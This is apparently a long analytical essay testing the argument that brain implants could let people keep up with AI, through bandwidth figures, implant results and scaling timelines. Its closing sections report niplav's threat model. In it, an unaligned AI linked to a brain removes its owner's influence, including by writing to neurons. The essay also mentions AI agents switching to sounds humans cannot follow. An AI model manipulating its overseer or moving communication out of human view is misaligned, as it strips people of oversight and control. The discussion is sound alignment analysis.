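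He imagines a carnival game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop if a screen shows a cat and the right hoop if it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A blind, paralysed player could take part by hearing "It's a cat" and answering "Left", and a robot could throw the ball. The player might score just as well but would miss most of the game, because the fun lies in spotting the animal, aiming, and feeling the ball leave the hand, which all involve much more information than the decision.

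Angle argues persuasively that people would value a high-capacity implant for the experience it gave them. That is a reason to restore a lost sense or perhaps add a new one, but it doesn't help anyone keep up with AI. A person who enjoys a game more doesn't necessarily make better decisions in it. On the question Musk raised, Angle is closer to Zheng and Meister. He thinks their analysis undermines the idea that the body holds back the mind, and that the mind may hold back the body instead.

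### Movement without thought

He supports that claim with a rough calculation. If each of 14 major joint groups can be in 10 positions, and a recorder notes them all 10 times a second, describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. That figure is too high because a real person's joints move together in predictable ways. Even so, it's hard to believe that 10 bits per second would be enough for anyone to run downstairs.

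Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski centred their criticism on this in a 2025 comment, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises their criticism as saying that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. On this view, movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of the information that passes through a person. For example, someone who trips but stays upright makes many quick, precise adjustments without deciding on any of them.

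Zheng and Meister had discussed unconscious perception, but mostly as a way of learning. They considered kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex adapted to the lack of other angles. If the kittens went from expecting any angle across 180 degrees to expecting a range of 40, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a good reason to doubt that people unconsciously store everything they see, but it doesn't cover the running, balancing and catching that Sauerbrei and Pruszynski have in mind.

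So the claim that "the brain works at 10 bits per second" is too broad. The narrower claim, that deliberate thought works at that speed, still holds, and it is the one that matters for Musk's argument, because people use deliberate thought to tell an AI what they want. Sauerbrei himself told Zimmer that Zheng and Meister's argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

An implant could still use the faster, unconscious signals to control a robotic arm more smoothly. Jiang describes how a high-capacity device might also detect attention, fatigue, emotion or the brain's response to an error. An AI with access to these signals might detect that its user dislikes an answer before the user says so. This would help with the problem Musk described in 2024, that a friendly AI has trouble finding out what people want because they communicate slowly.

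But much of what the device picked up would be words and actions the user was only considering. Jiang points out that a word may be active in the brain's language system when it's only one of several that the person might use, and that people prepare actions and then cancel them. A device that sent every candidate word would make its user sound like several people talking at once. If the user has to choose which word to send, the exchange slows to the speed of conscious thought, but if the AI chooses, the user loses some control over what they say. The AI can learn more about the person from these signals, but the person doesn't understand or direct any more of what the AI does.

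### More input, and better brains

Musk focused on output because people take in information faster than they send it. Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that people already have plenty of input. The eyes deliver a large amount of data, and the brain has a large visual system that evolved to interpret it. More input would do little to speed up thinking and learning unless the rest of the brain also improved.

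The figures support him. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that each human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. That is far less than the cones gather, but still a million times the rate at which people act. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would end up with less than 4 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Even if more information were available, the person would still have to attend to it and understand it.

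Taking in an AI's answer often needs more time than asking for it. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a model of how people and AI agents work together, treats the length of an exchange as the sum of two times:

time = (bits sent ÷ sending rate) + (bits received ÷ receiving rate)

Suppose someone types a 100-word request and reads a 1,000-word reply. At five characters a word and one bit a character, they send 500 bits and receive 5,000. A fast typist needs 50 seconds for the request. Xie and Alanwar give 238 words a minute as the usual speed for reading non-fiction, or about 20 bits per second, so the reply takes a little over four minutes. An implant that sent the request instantly would shorten this five-minute exchange by a sixth. For someone who types at average speed, it would shorten the exchange by about a third.

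Zheng and Meister report that speed readers can skim up to 700 words a minute, but they understand less. It is easier for the AI to shorten its reply, or to draw a graph that readers can take in at a glance, than for them to read faster.

In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a reply to investors in brain implants, the neurologist Mijail Serruya compares people with bonobos. Both have much the same eyes, ears and hands, but people can do far more with them because of how their brains are organised, including circuits for language and a more developed prefrontal cortex. Serruya writes that "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo", because a faster connection doesn't improve the brain's own processing.

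Serruya also counts the voice among the similar channels, which is doubtful. Xie and Alanwar note that apes can barely learn new sounds, which is why a bonobo answers a researcher with a keyboard. But the keyboard strengthens Serruya's argument, since it lets the animal communicate without its voice. Bonobos with keyboards can communicate a good deal more than those without, but they still don't write letters.

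The comparison shows that a good channel isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out that a better one would help humans. Musk could also reply that he wants to connect people to an AI, which would bring its own intelligence. But if a bonobo were connected to a human-level AI, only the AI would be proving theorems, and the two could do the same over a video call. For the bonobo to understand the proofs, its own brain would have to change. Serruya therefore thinks that augmentation would need an added system with brain-like circuits that develops alongside the owner's brain, and that more channels alone won't be enough.

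### People and AI on the same scale

Musk compares a person's 10 bits per second with a computer's trillion, a ratio of 100 billion, but the two figures measure different things. Zheng and Meister arrive at 10 by counting only the information in a person's activity that is unpredictable and relevant to the task. The trillion is a raw data rate, which counts every bit whether or not it is new to the recipient. People's raw rate is much higher than 10, since the cones in two eyes can gather more than 3 billion bits per second.

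For a fair comparison, treat the AI as another typist. Suppose it writes 100 tokens a second and an average token is four characters long. At one bit per character,

100 tokens per second × 4 characters per token × 1 bit per character = 400 bits per second

That is 40 times as fast as the human typist. Chatbot users can see this difference, but it is far smaller than a factor of 100 billion.

The speed of 100 tokens a second is an assumption, and the actual speed depends on the model and the hardware. At 1,000 tokens a second, the AI would convey 4,000 bits per second and be 400 times as fast as the typist. The number of copies running matters more. A person can do one thing at a time, while a company with enough computers can run thousands of copies of the same model on different tasks at once. The next table gives the results for 10,000 copies. Its last column generously assumes that an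 implant lets a person communicate at 50 bits per second, the top of Zheng and Meister's range.

| AI system | Bits per second | Multiple of a person at 10 bits per second | Multiple of a person at 50 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, 100 tokens per second | 400 | 40 | 8 |
| One copy, 1,000 tokens per second | 4,000 | 400 | 80 |
| 10,000 copies, 100 tokens per second | 4 million | 400,000 | 80,000 |
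| 10,000 copies, 1,000 tokens per second | 40 million | 4 million | 800,000 |

In one hour, 10,000 copies at the slower speed would write as much as a fast typist could in about 200 years of full-time work. Meister told Scientific American that the mismatch between human senses and human behaviour wouldn't be so large "if we could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel". AI systems can already do roughly that, but an implant that speeds up one train of thought doesn't let a person follow a second at the same time.

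The multiplication overstates the difference in some ways. If the copies all write similar things, most of the bits are redundant. People can also work in parallel by forming organisations. Matching the 10,000 copies would take 400,000 typists, and some employers have more staff than that. The number of bits also doesn't measure quality, since a chatbot could produce more bits of small talk in a day than the proof of a famous theorem contains.

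In another way, the table understates the gap. Members of an organisation have to keep one another informed by talking and writing, at a few tens of bits per second at best. AI systems don't have to communicate this way. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents, speaking English, discovered that they were both AI and switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow. Copies of an AI system can share far more by exchanging files. A trained model that takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, could be sent over a trillion-bit-per-second link in eight seconds, along with everything it had learned, whereas a surgeon needs years to pass on a fraction of what she knows. Musk's trillion therefore gives some indication of how fast AI systems can share what they know, though it is a poor measure of how fast they think.

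This comparison could underestimate people's speed if Jiang's unmeasured inner stream exists. If people think at 1,000 bits per second and an implant could carry all of it, a linked person would be faster than a single AI writing 100 tokens per second, but still 4,000 times slower than the 10,000 copies combined.

### Snails and highways

If the speed of thought is the limit, premise 2 remains true, since people do communicate slowly. Premise 3 fails, or is at least much weaker, because people who could communicate instantly would still have to work out what to ask for and whether to believe the answer. Implants then look like a poor remedy for falling behind. But the worry about falling behind may well grow, because a company might engineer a faster channel, while nobody has a plan for making a living adult think faster within a few years.

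Zheng and Meister write that roads, bridges and junctions suit creatures that process 10 bits per second. Once the last human driver has retired, they argue, engineers can rebuild the roads for machines that process thousands of bits per second, and people will have to stay off them, "just as snails should avoid the highways". A faster link to the machines would give people more information about the traffic, but people would still be too slow to share the road.

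The comparison fits driving or share trading, where a moment's delay can decide the outcome. It fits less well when people can take their time. A town can spend two years arguing about whether to build a motorway, and the speed of the cars doesn't affect how well it decides. The townspeople's understanding of the plans would matter more, particularly if AI had drawn them up, and to understand them they would need better judgement or better advice more than a faster connection.

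## Can brain implants improve fast enough?

If deliberate thought runs at about 10 bits per second, even a perfect implant would do little for people who can already talk. But if Musk is right that people can think faster than they can communicate, premise 4 matters a great deal, because implants would have to become much better than speech before AI got too far ahead. In December 2026, the best implants let paralysed people communicate at a third to a half of the speed of ordinary conversation.

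### From firing neurons to words and movements

Casey Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He is paralysed, and his speech is very hard to understand. In 2023 a surgeon put 256 electrodes into the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system turns his attempts to talk into text.

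When Harrell tries to say a word, neurons fire much as they would to move his lips, tongue and jaw. Each firing produces a tiny voltage spike, and the electrodes measure the nearby voltage 30,000 times a second. Software counts the spikes and measures the strength of the signal at the frequencies where spikes occur. That gives two numbers per electrode, or 512 in all, every 20 milliseconds. A neural network trained on his earlier sentences converts these numbers into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds of American English. A language model with a vocabulary of 125,000 words then finds the most likely string of words that fits those sounds.

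If the network can't tell a *b* from a *p*, the language model will choose "I walked the dog in the park" over "in the bark". This helps a lot, but the remaining mistakes can be fluent. A sentence that Harrell rated "mostly correct" came out as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, warn that a language model's predictions can outweigh the evidence from the brain.

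To move a cursor, Harrell imagines moving his hand. Some neurons fire more when he tries to go left, others when he tries to go up. In the simplest decoder, the cursor's velocity is a weighted sum of the activity on all the electrodes. The software calculates the weights from activity recorded while he aims at targets in known positions. A second decoder registers a click when he tries to squeeze his hand. The signals drift from day to day, so the system keeps retraining itself while he uses it.

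Writing to the brain is harder than reading from it. A decoder can misread many neurons and still get the word right, and researchers can train it because they know which sentence the person was trying to say. Nobody knows which neurons would have to fire in a particular person's brain to make that person think of Lisbon. Electrodes are also imprecise. Their current activates many neighbouring neurons and passing fibres at once, whereas a thought presumably depends on particular cells scattered among them. Too much current can damage tissue or set off a seizure.

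Implants that send signals into the nervous system work best where the nerves are arranged in an orderly way. Cochlear implants restore useful hearing with about two dozen electrodes or fewer, because the inner ear is laid out by pitch. Science Corporation, a Californian company, has a retinal chip with 378 pixels that has let people who had lost their central vision read letters again. Both devices feed a sense that healthy people already have, so an AI that used them to send information to a healthy person would still be relying on hearing or sight.

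### How researchers score a cursor

Researchers usually test a cursor on a grid of squares. The computer lights up one square at random and the user has to select it. Pandarinath and colleagues described the usual score in 2017, in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*:

bit rate = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) ÷ time

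*N* is the number of squares. The formula subtracts one, as if one of the squares were a backspace key. Each wrong selection cancels a right one, because a typist who hits the wrong key has to use another keystroke to delete the mistake.

Neuralink's version of the test, Webgrid, can use a 35-by-35 grid, which has 1,225 squares. Each net correct selection is then worth log₂ 1,224, or about 10.26 bits. Someone who gets 53 right and 3 wrong in a minute has 50 net correct selections and scores 10.26 × 50 ÷ 60, or about 8.5 bits per second. *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, a page on the fan site ElonX, gives the best score at Neuralink as 17.1 bits per second, or about 100 net correct selections a minute.

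The grid score of 8.5 bits per second and a fast typist's 10 measure different things. Every square on the grid is equally likely to be the target, so each selection conveys the full 10.26 bits, compared with about one bit for a letter of English. If the same person picked letters at the same rate of 50 a minute, they would write ten words a minute and convey about 0.8 bits per second, a tenth of their grid score. They would also have to decide what to write, while on the grid the computer chooses the target.

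The score also depends on the grid. With the same implant, Harrell scored 2.90 bits per second on a 14-by-14 grid and 1.67 on a 6-by-6 grid, which has larger squares. An eye tracker, which needs no surgery, beat the implant on the 6-by-6 grid with 2.59 but scored only 0.80 on the 14-by-14 grid.

### What implants could do by late 2026

The three participants in the 2017 study scored between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that by January 2026 several Neuralink participants had passed the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people manage with a mouse, and that one exceeded 10 in his first week. Noland Arbaugh used to tap a screen with a stick held in his mouth, as Vance describes, so a cursor that works like a mouse is a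 huge improvement for him. Someone who can already use a mouse would undergo brain surgery to get roughly the same control of a cursor.

Speech implants convey more language than cursors do. The academic results in the table below come from *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field. Neuralink's results come from *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家. Each row describes one person, and both UC Davis rows describe Harrell.

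| Implant or method | Electrodes | Words per minute | Words wrong | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2021 | On the brain's surface | 15 | 25.6% | 50 |
| Stanford, 2023 | Four arrays in the cortex | 62 | 23.8% | 125,000 |
| San Francisco, 2023 | 253 on the surface | 78 | 25.5% | 1,024 |
| UC Davis, 2024 | 256 in the cortex | 32 | 2.5% | 125,000 |
| UC Davis, 2026 | 256 in the cortex | 56 in daily use | 0.8% when copying prompts | 125,000 |
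| Neuralink, 2026 | About 1,000 in the cortex | 75 | 5.8% | 125,000 |
| Typing on a phone | None | 36 | | |
| Conversation | None | 160 | | |

The phone and conversation speeds come from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. The evidence in that review is thin, since 71 of the 112 studies it covers had a single participant.

Speeds have hardly risen since 2023, but accuracy has improved greatly. Neuralink's implant gets one word in 17 wrong, which makes it usable, whereas an implant that gets one word in four wrong is exhausting to talk through. Small vocabularies can make a system look better than it is, though. One San Francisco implant reached 91 words a minute when its user chose from 50 stock phrases, but only 48 with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, according to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech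 Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026).

Neuralink's figure comes from the participant's first week, and the company hasn't said what kind of test it was. Harrell's results are more impressive in one respect, because he has used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He has said almost two million words with it and kept a full-time job. Before he had the implant, expert interpreters could relay 6.8 words a minute for him.

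His best accuracy and his best speed were measured under different conditions. Card and colleagues measured more than 99 per cent accuracy when he copied prompts while voicing the words, at about 31 words a minute. When he only mouthed them, he reached 50 words a minute and 96.5 per cent accuracy. In daily life, 53 per cent of his sentences came out exactly right, he corrected another 13 per cent, and 26 per cent were mostly right. At one bit per character, 56 words a minute is a little under 5 bits per second.

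All these systems decode a person's attempts to move the muscles of speech, so the speed of ordinary speech is probably close to their limit. Going faster would mean decoding something that comes before the movements. In September 2026, Matt Angle's company, Paradromics, reported that its first long-term participant, who received the implant in June, had used it to talk to her grandchildren on a live phone call. The company also reported distinct patterns of brain activity for speech she attempted and speech she only imagined, but it didn't say that imagined speech was faster.

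Typing implants are slower. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that two people typed at up to 22 words a minute by imagining moving their fingers on a keyboard. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that one of them had started at 30 to 40 characters a minute and reached 110 with practice, without a change in the decoder's design.

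Paradromics' *Clinical Study* page also advertises more than 200 bits per second for its device, 10 to 20 times what Neuralink and the academic consortium BrainGate have demonstrated. The company got this result by playing sequences of tones to sheep and working out from their auditory cortex which tones they had heard. That is a good test of the hardware, but it doesn't show communication at 200 bits per second, because the sheep were only listening. Paradromics cautions against expecting the result to carry over directly to other uses.

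### Gentler routes into the brain

Penetrating electrodes give the sharpest signals and do the most damage. Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading a stent with 16 electrodes through the jugular vein to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. In an Australian trial, four severely paralysed people used the device at home for up to a year and it caused them no serious harm, according to *Technological Advances and Medical Applications of Implantable Electronic Devices*. But 16 electrodes recording through the wall of a vein can't pick up much. If a comparison by Paradromics is right, Synchron's users communicate at 1 or 2 bits per second.

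Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film on the surface of the brain and can use about 4,000 electrodes without piercing it. In 2025 American regulators cleared the film for up to 30 days of use at a time. *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* reports that a similar surface device reached 4.15 bits per second on a grid of 255 targets during a 12-day test in one person. Science Corporation is also trying a chip that holds living neurons, which grow connections into the brain, and has tested this approach in mice.

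Merge Labs, Altman's company, plans to connect to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive signals with ultrasound, which travels deep into tissue. Most of the evidence that this could work comes from its founders' earlier academic research. Two of the founders, Sumner Norman and Mikhail Shapiro, took part in experiments that used ultrasound to track blood flow in monkeys' brains. From the images, software could predict which of up to eight directions a monkey was about to move in. Each prediction conveys at most three bits, and blood flow takes seconds to respond to neural activity, so this method conveys information more slowly than typing.

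The molecules are supposed to make up for that. Shapiro's laboratory has engineered cells to produce tiny gas-filled protein shells that scatter ultrasound, and made versions whose echo changes with a cell's chemistry. Neurons that carried such shells might reveal their activity more directly than blood does. Using the shells in people would require safely delivering the genes for them to a very large number of neurons. The skull also distorts ultrasound, and the monkeys had a piece of theirs removed. Merge Labs' approach could in principle reach far more neurons than electrodes can, but the technique its founders have demonstrated is much slower than Harrell's implant.

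### Checking Musk's dates

In April 2017 Musk estimated that people without disabilities could use an implant in about eight to ten years, or between 2025 and April 2027. In November 2026 Neuralink announced that American regulators had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the large study that normally comes before an application to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that the trial may admit people with ALS and that the implant remains investigational. No healthy customer is likely to have one by April 2027. China may be ahead on approvals. The blog Live in the Future reports that China's regulator cleared an implant from Neuracle for sale in March 2026, but that device is for adults with spinal cord injuries.

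In 2024, Musk added another condition to his estimate, which was that thousands of patients should first have used implants for years. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and a little over 30 in November. At that rate, the number would double about every year and a half and reach 3,000 around 2037. Sales to patients could speed this up considerably, but those patients would still need to use the implants for years.

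Musk made a bolder forecast in August 2024, when he told Lex Fridman that someone with a Neuralink implant would outperform a professional gamer within a year or two. The longer deadline passed in August 2026, and the forecast appears to have failed. The scores Neuralink had released by January 2026 put its best participants slightly ahead of ordinary people using a mouse, and professional gamers are much better than ordinary people. Musk also predicted in 2024 that Neuralink would exceed the world record "by orders of magnitude" in the coming years, and mentioned 100 bits per second. Getting from 3.7 bits per second to just over 10 took nine years, a doubling about every six years. At that pace, reaching 100 would take another 20 years.

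### From a thousand connections to hundreds of millions

Cursors and speech need few connections. Most of the threads in Arbaugh's Neuralink implant pulled back out of his brain, and only 10 to 15 per cent of his electrodes kept working. That left between 100 and 150. The array that a paralysed patient received in 2004 had nearly as many, 96, according to *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians. Arbaugh still set a record for cursor control. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* reports that the second recipient, Alex, had 39 per cent of his electrodes working and beat the previous best score for any rival device on his first day. Much of their success evidently came from better software.

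To merge with a person as a third layer of the mind, an AI would have to exchange signals with the brain roughly as the brain's regions do with one another. Some enthusiasts for brain links estimate that this would take a few hundred million connections. That is a reasonable guess, since about 200 million nerve fibres join the brain's two halves.

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. Researchers using microscopes have since exceeded that trend in animals. In 2021 Demas and colleagues recorded about a million neurons in a mouse, taking roughly two images a second, but they needed a window in the mouse's skull and neurons engineered to glow, neither of which suits people. Human implants have gone from 96 electrodes in 2004 to 1,024 in 2024, doubling every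 5.9 years. That pace is similar to the one for neurons, though one electrode may pick up several neurons or none.

Going from 1,024 connections to 300 million takes log₂(300,000,000 ÷ 1,024), or about 18.2 doublings. Starting at the end of 2026:

| Doubling time | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years, as in Stevenson and Kording's data | 134 | About 2160 |
| 5.9 years, as in human implants since 2004 | 107 | About 2135 |
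| 2 years | 36 | About 2063 |
| 1 year | 18 | About 2045 |
| 6 months | 9 | About 2036 |
| 3 months | 4.5 | Mid-2031 |

Musk expects AI to exceed the intelligence of all humanity by about 2031, so on his timetable the number of connections would have to double every three months. IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* covers his plans for the next implant. If "3X" means three times as many electrodes, and patients get them in 2027, three years after Arbaugh got his implant, the doubling time would be about two years. That is much faster than the historical rate, but implants still wouldn't have enough connections until the 2060s.

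The answer depends more on the target than on the starting point. Beginning with Precision's 4,000 electrodes saves only two doublings. If a million connections were enough, ten doublings would do, which at two years each would take until about 2046.

### Heat, surgery and approval

Steady doubling also assumes that implants won't hit a physical limit, such as heat. Suppose each channel uses ten microwatts, roughly what a low-power recording chip needs per channel. A thousand channels would then use a hundredth of a watt, and the body can easily carry away that much heat. Three hundred million would use 3,000 watts, as much as a kettle, while the brain itself uses about 20. Safety standards generally allow the surface of an implant to be only about 2 °C warmer than the body. Engineers would have to cut the power per channel more than a thousandfold or put most of the electronics outside the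 skull.

Getting the data out is also difficult. If each channel reported only whether it had detected a spike in the last millisecond, 300 million channels would produce 300 billion bits a second. Neuralink's implant uses Bluetooth, which carries a few million bits a second. Optical cables could carry that much data, but they would have to pass through the skin, giving bacteria a way in. Harrell's implant has wires through his skin, and his carers need about 20 minutes a day to connect it.

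Neuralink's robot inserts threads that hold 16 electrodes each, so 300 million electrodes would need almost 19 million threads. At one thread a second, the operation would last 217 days. Every thread also displaces tissue and may tear a small blood vessel, and the brain tends to form scar tissue around whatever stays in it. The best argument for Merge Labs' plan, or for living neurons, is that either would avoid millions of separate insertions.

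No method does well on everything. Khajehnejad and colleagues note that surface electrodes cover more of the brain, penetrating ones record finer detail, and devices in blood vessels are easier to implant but give weaker signals. Penetrating electrodes have lasted longer than many people feared. After 19 months, more than 90 per cent of the electrodes on each of Harrell's arrays were still detecting spikes. But a healthy 30-year-old who wanted to keep up with AI would need either an implant that lasted for decades or repeated brain surgery to replace it with newer models.

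Regulators weigh such risks against what the patient gains. Harrell went from about 7 words a minute to 56 and can talk to his daughter, whereas a healthy person would slow from 160 words a minute to 75. Until an implant lets healthy people do something they can't do by speaking or typing, regulators have little reason to approve even a fairly safe one for them. Doctors in the United States may use an approved device for purposes outside its approval, so some healthy people might get implants sooner if they found a willing surgeon.

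### Could AI speed up the research?

When Arbaugh had his operation in January 2024, the best public language models did poorly in secondary-school mathematics contests. In October 2026, AI proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open for 35 years. Over roughly the same period, the speed of the fastest speech implants went from 78 to 75 words a minute, and the share of words they got wrong fell from a quarter to about one in 17.

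Some of that improvement came from AI, which could bring more. Harrell has had the same 256 electrodes since 2023. His accuracy rose partly because his researchers replaced the neural network that identifies speech sounds with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. His speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50 after he stopped voicing the words. The 3,800 hours of recordings from his home may be the largest set of single-neuron recordings from one person, his researchers say in UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026). Decoders now transfer poorly from one brain to another, but more data of this kind might let a new user start with one that already partly works. AI could also design better chips and electrode materials.

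AI can't make patients heal faster or shorten a year of follow-up to a month. Neuralink's speech trial will enrol about six people, and its main measure is how many suffer harm from the device or the surgery in the first 12 months. Suppose each new generation of implant takes six years of design and laboratory work, then four years of following patients. If AI did the engineering instantly, each generation would still take four years. If each generation had ten times as many electrodes as the last, reaching 300 million would take about five and a half generations, or 22 years.

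Regulators could accept shorter trials, and a company might skip generations of implants if something like Merge Labs' molecules worked. But AI that speeds up implant research will probably speed up AI research more, because AI research doesn't have to wait for patients to heal. Yudkowsky and Soares expected engineers to finish the racecar before the cyborg horse for much the same reason. An AI that could do six years of engineering in an afternoon would already be the kind of system the implants were meant to help people keep up with.

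## Would an AI linked to a brain share its owner's aims?

Even a perfect implant wouldn't prove premise 5, that a closely linked AI will act as part of the person. Musk argues by analogy that the clever cortex already serves the limbic system's desires, so an AI might serve both of them.

Comparing an AI to the cortex leaves out why the cortex and the limbic system work together. They evolved together, grow from the same genes and share a body, so if the person starves, both die. Neither can leave the body or run a copy of itself elsewhere. An AI in a data centre, by contrast, gets its behaviour from a company's training, can work for a million other people at the same time, and keeps running after its owner's death.

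The cortex also isn't a separate agent that chose to help the limbic system. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav calls the comparison "leaky" because the limbic system isn't a more intelligent optimiser whose goals differ from the cortex's. In Musk's version the cortex is the more intelligent of the two, but the objection still applies with the roles reversed, because nobody has seen a cortex pursue a plan of its own without the rest of the brain.

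Even this partnership has conflicts. Dieters resist the limbic system's urge to eat, and people with addictions often give in to cravings they want to resist. Contraception lets people satisfy the desire for sex without the reproduction for which it evolved. An AI could similarly give its owner the feeling of satisfaction without the thing the owner cared about. If the AI felt like part of the owner, as Musk hopes, the owner might be slower to notice, because people question a stranger's advice more readily than an idea that seems to be their own.

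### The dilemma

If the AI at the other end of the link is already aligned, people don't need the link for safety. Carl Shulman, a researcher quoted by a commenter on niplav's post, thought that making AI safe this way "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with, and so is superfluous". (AGI is AI with human-level general abilities.) He added that an aligned AGI could provide the link later if people wanted one.

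If the AI isn't aligned, the link gives a system with different aims access to its owner's brain. niplav argues that such an AI would have a reason to remove its human partner's influence, since a partner who can change its plans can prevent it from achieving its aims. A link that writes to the brain would give it a new way to remove that influence. People have some defences against manipulation by speech because their ancestors faced it, but those ancestors never had to resist direct changes to their neurons. A link that only reads from the brain would avoid this danger, although the AI could still learn a lot about how to influence its owner by other means.

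niplav also suspects that "merging" is mostly a name for faster interaction. A person at a keyboard can already rate an AI's answers or inspect its workings, only more slowly. If an implant made someone twice as good at supervising an AI, the advantage would disappear once the AI became twice as capable.

The dilemma has two gaps. The first is that it assumes the AI already has goals when it is connected, and a prosthesis might not. In a 2015 survey excerpted in a comment on the post, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy suggested that an extension with the same basic architecture as the brain might gradually integrate with it and leave the person's values roughly intact. An extension that started untrained and learned alongside its owner could pick up its aims from them. This is probably the best version of premise 5, but such an extension is very different from a language model that a company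 has finished training before anyone connects to it. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that connecting a brain to programs unlike itself could produce "cyborg values" that differ from ordinary human ones.

Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might aim to help people and still misunderstand what they want. Even simple implants can have this problem. Kang, Khorasani and colleagues (2023) write in *Neural computations for brain machine interface applications* that most brain-computer interfaces potentially suffer from it, because the user and the decoder are both learning and have to adapt to each other. A decoder wired to the motor cortex still has to learn from data what its user is trying to do. A brain link might usefully supply such data to a larger AI as well.

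### Brain data as evidence of what people want

The philosopher Robert Long distinguishes three ways BCIs might matter for AI. Enhancement would make people more capable, a merge would join them with AI, and alignment aid would give developers better information about people. Alignment aid largely avoids the dilemma because it only requires reading brain activity. Volunteers could provide the recordings while the AI is still in training, so most people would never need a device.

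Developers already train AI on human preferences. People compare or rate its answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the AI to give answers that the second model scores highly. Long suggests that recording the raters' brains could yield more data per session, and richer data. A rater who marks a joke as good may also find it slightly cruel, and few people could report a dozen such reactions to every answer.

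Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a formula for this. In simplified form, the training score for an answer is

score = *r* + *αB* − *βD*

Here *r* is the predicted rating, *B* is a brain signal of how much the rater values the answer, and *D* measures how far the AI has drifted from its earlier behaviour. The weights *α* and *β* set how much *B* and *D* count. Suppose one answer has a predicted rating of 0.8 and a brain signal of 0.2, while another has 0.7 and 0.6. If *α* is 0.5 and both have the same drift, the first scores 0.9 and the second 1.0 before counting drift, so training favours the second despite its lower predicted rating. Nobody can scan a rater for each of millions of answers, so another model would have to predict *B*. Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, offers this as theory and reports no experiment.

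*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports an early test of a simpler idea, using brain signals to detect when a person is dissatisfied with an AI's output. Ten people looked at AI-generated images and pressed a button to mark each one as satisfactory or not, while sensors on the scalp recorded their brain activity. A decoder learned to predict their answers from the activity just before the button press, with 80.68 per cent accuracy. When it detected dissatisfaction, an AI model rewrote the prompt and the system generated another image. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that users found satisfactory rose from about 65 to 92 per cent.

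The improvement is weak evidence for the value of brain data, because the comparison was with the first image. Rewriting the prompt several times might have helped just as much if users had pressed a button instead. A button press would also have conveyed a full bit of information, whereas the decoder's output conveys about 0.29 bits if satisfied and unsatisfied responses are equally common and it errs equally often on both. The system is meant for people who can't press buttons, and for them 0.29 bits could be very useful.

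The decoder is also limited by its training method. It learned from the participants' own ratings, so it learned to predict what they would say. Zhang and colleagues excluded images that a participant rated differently the second time, since mixed feelings don't produce a clear signal. But those are the cases in which someone might most want to know more than the rating shows. Long argues more generally that developers have to link brain signals to actual feelings before they can use the signals, which could be hard.

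In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried to teach AI about morality using brain scans of people judging whether actions were right or wrong. They trained more than a thousand versions of small language models on moral questions, the scans or both. Adding the scans didn't reliably improve the models' moral judgements, and didn't make their internal activity significantly more like the brain's. In the largest model, the correlation with brain activity went from 0.271 to 0.273. The models had fewer than a billion parameters and there were few scans, so a larger experiment might do better.

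*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues that brain data is worth collecting only if behaviour can't reveal the same information or if recordings provide more bits for the money. Implants in the cortex can roughly match the 10 bits per second that people convey through behaviour, but they require surgery. Less invasive methods are mostly much slower. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) explores judging an AI agent's performance from brain signals measured with infrared light shone through the skull. The survey's best figure for that technology is 0.078 bits per second, or about 13 seconds for a single yes-or-no answer. Long wonders whether brain signals would be much better than asking people to rate things from 1 to 10, and notes that facial expressions, pupil size and heart rate are also available.

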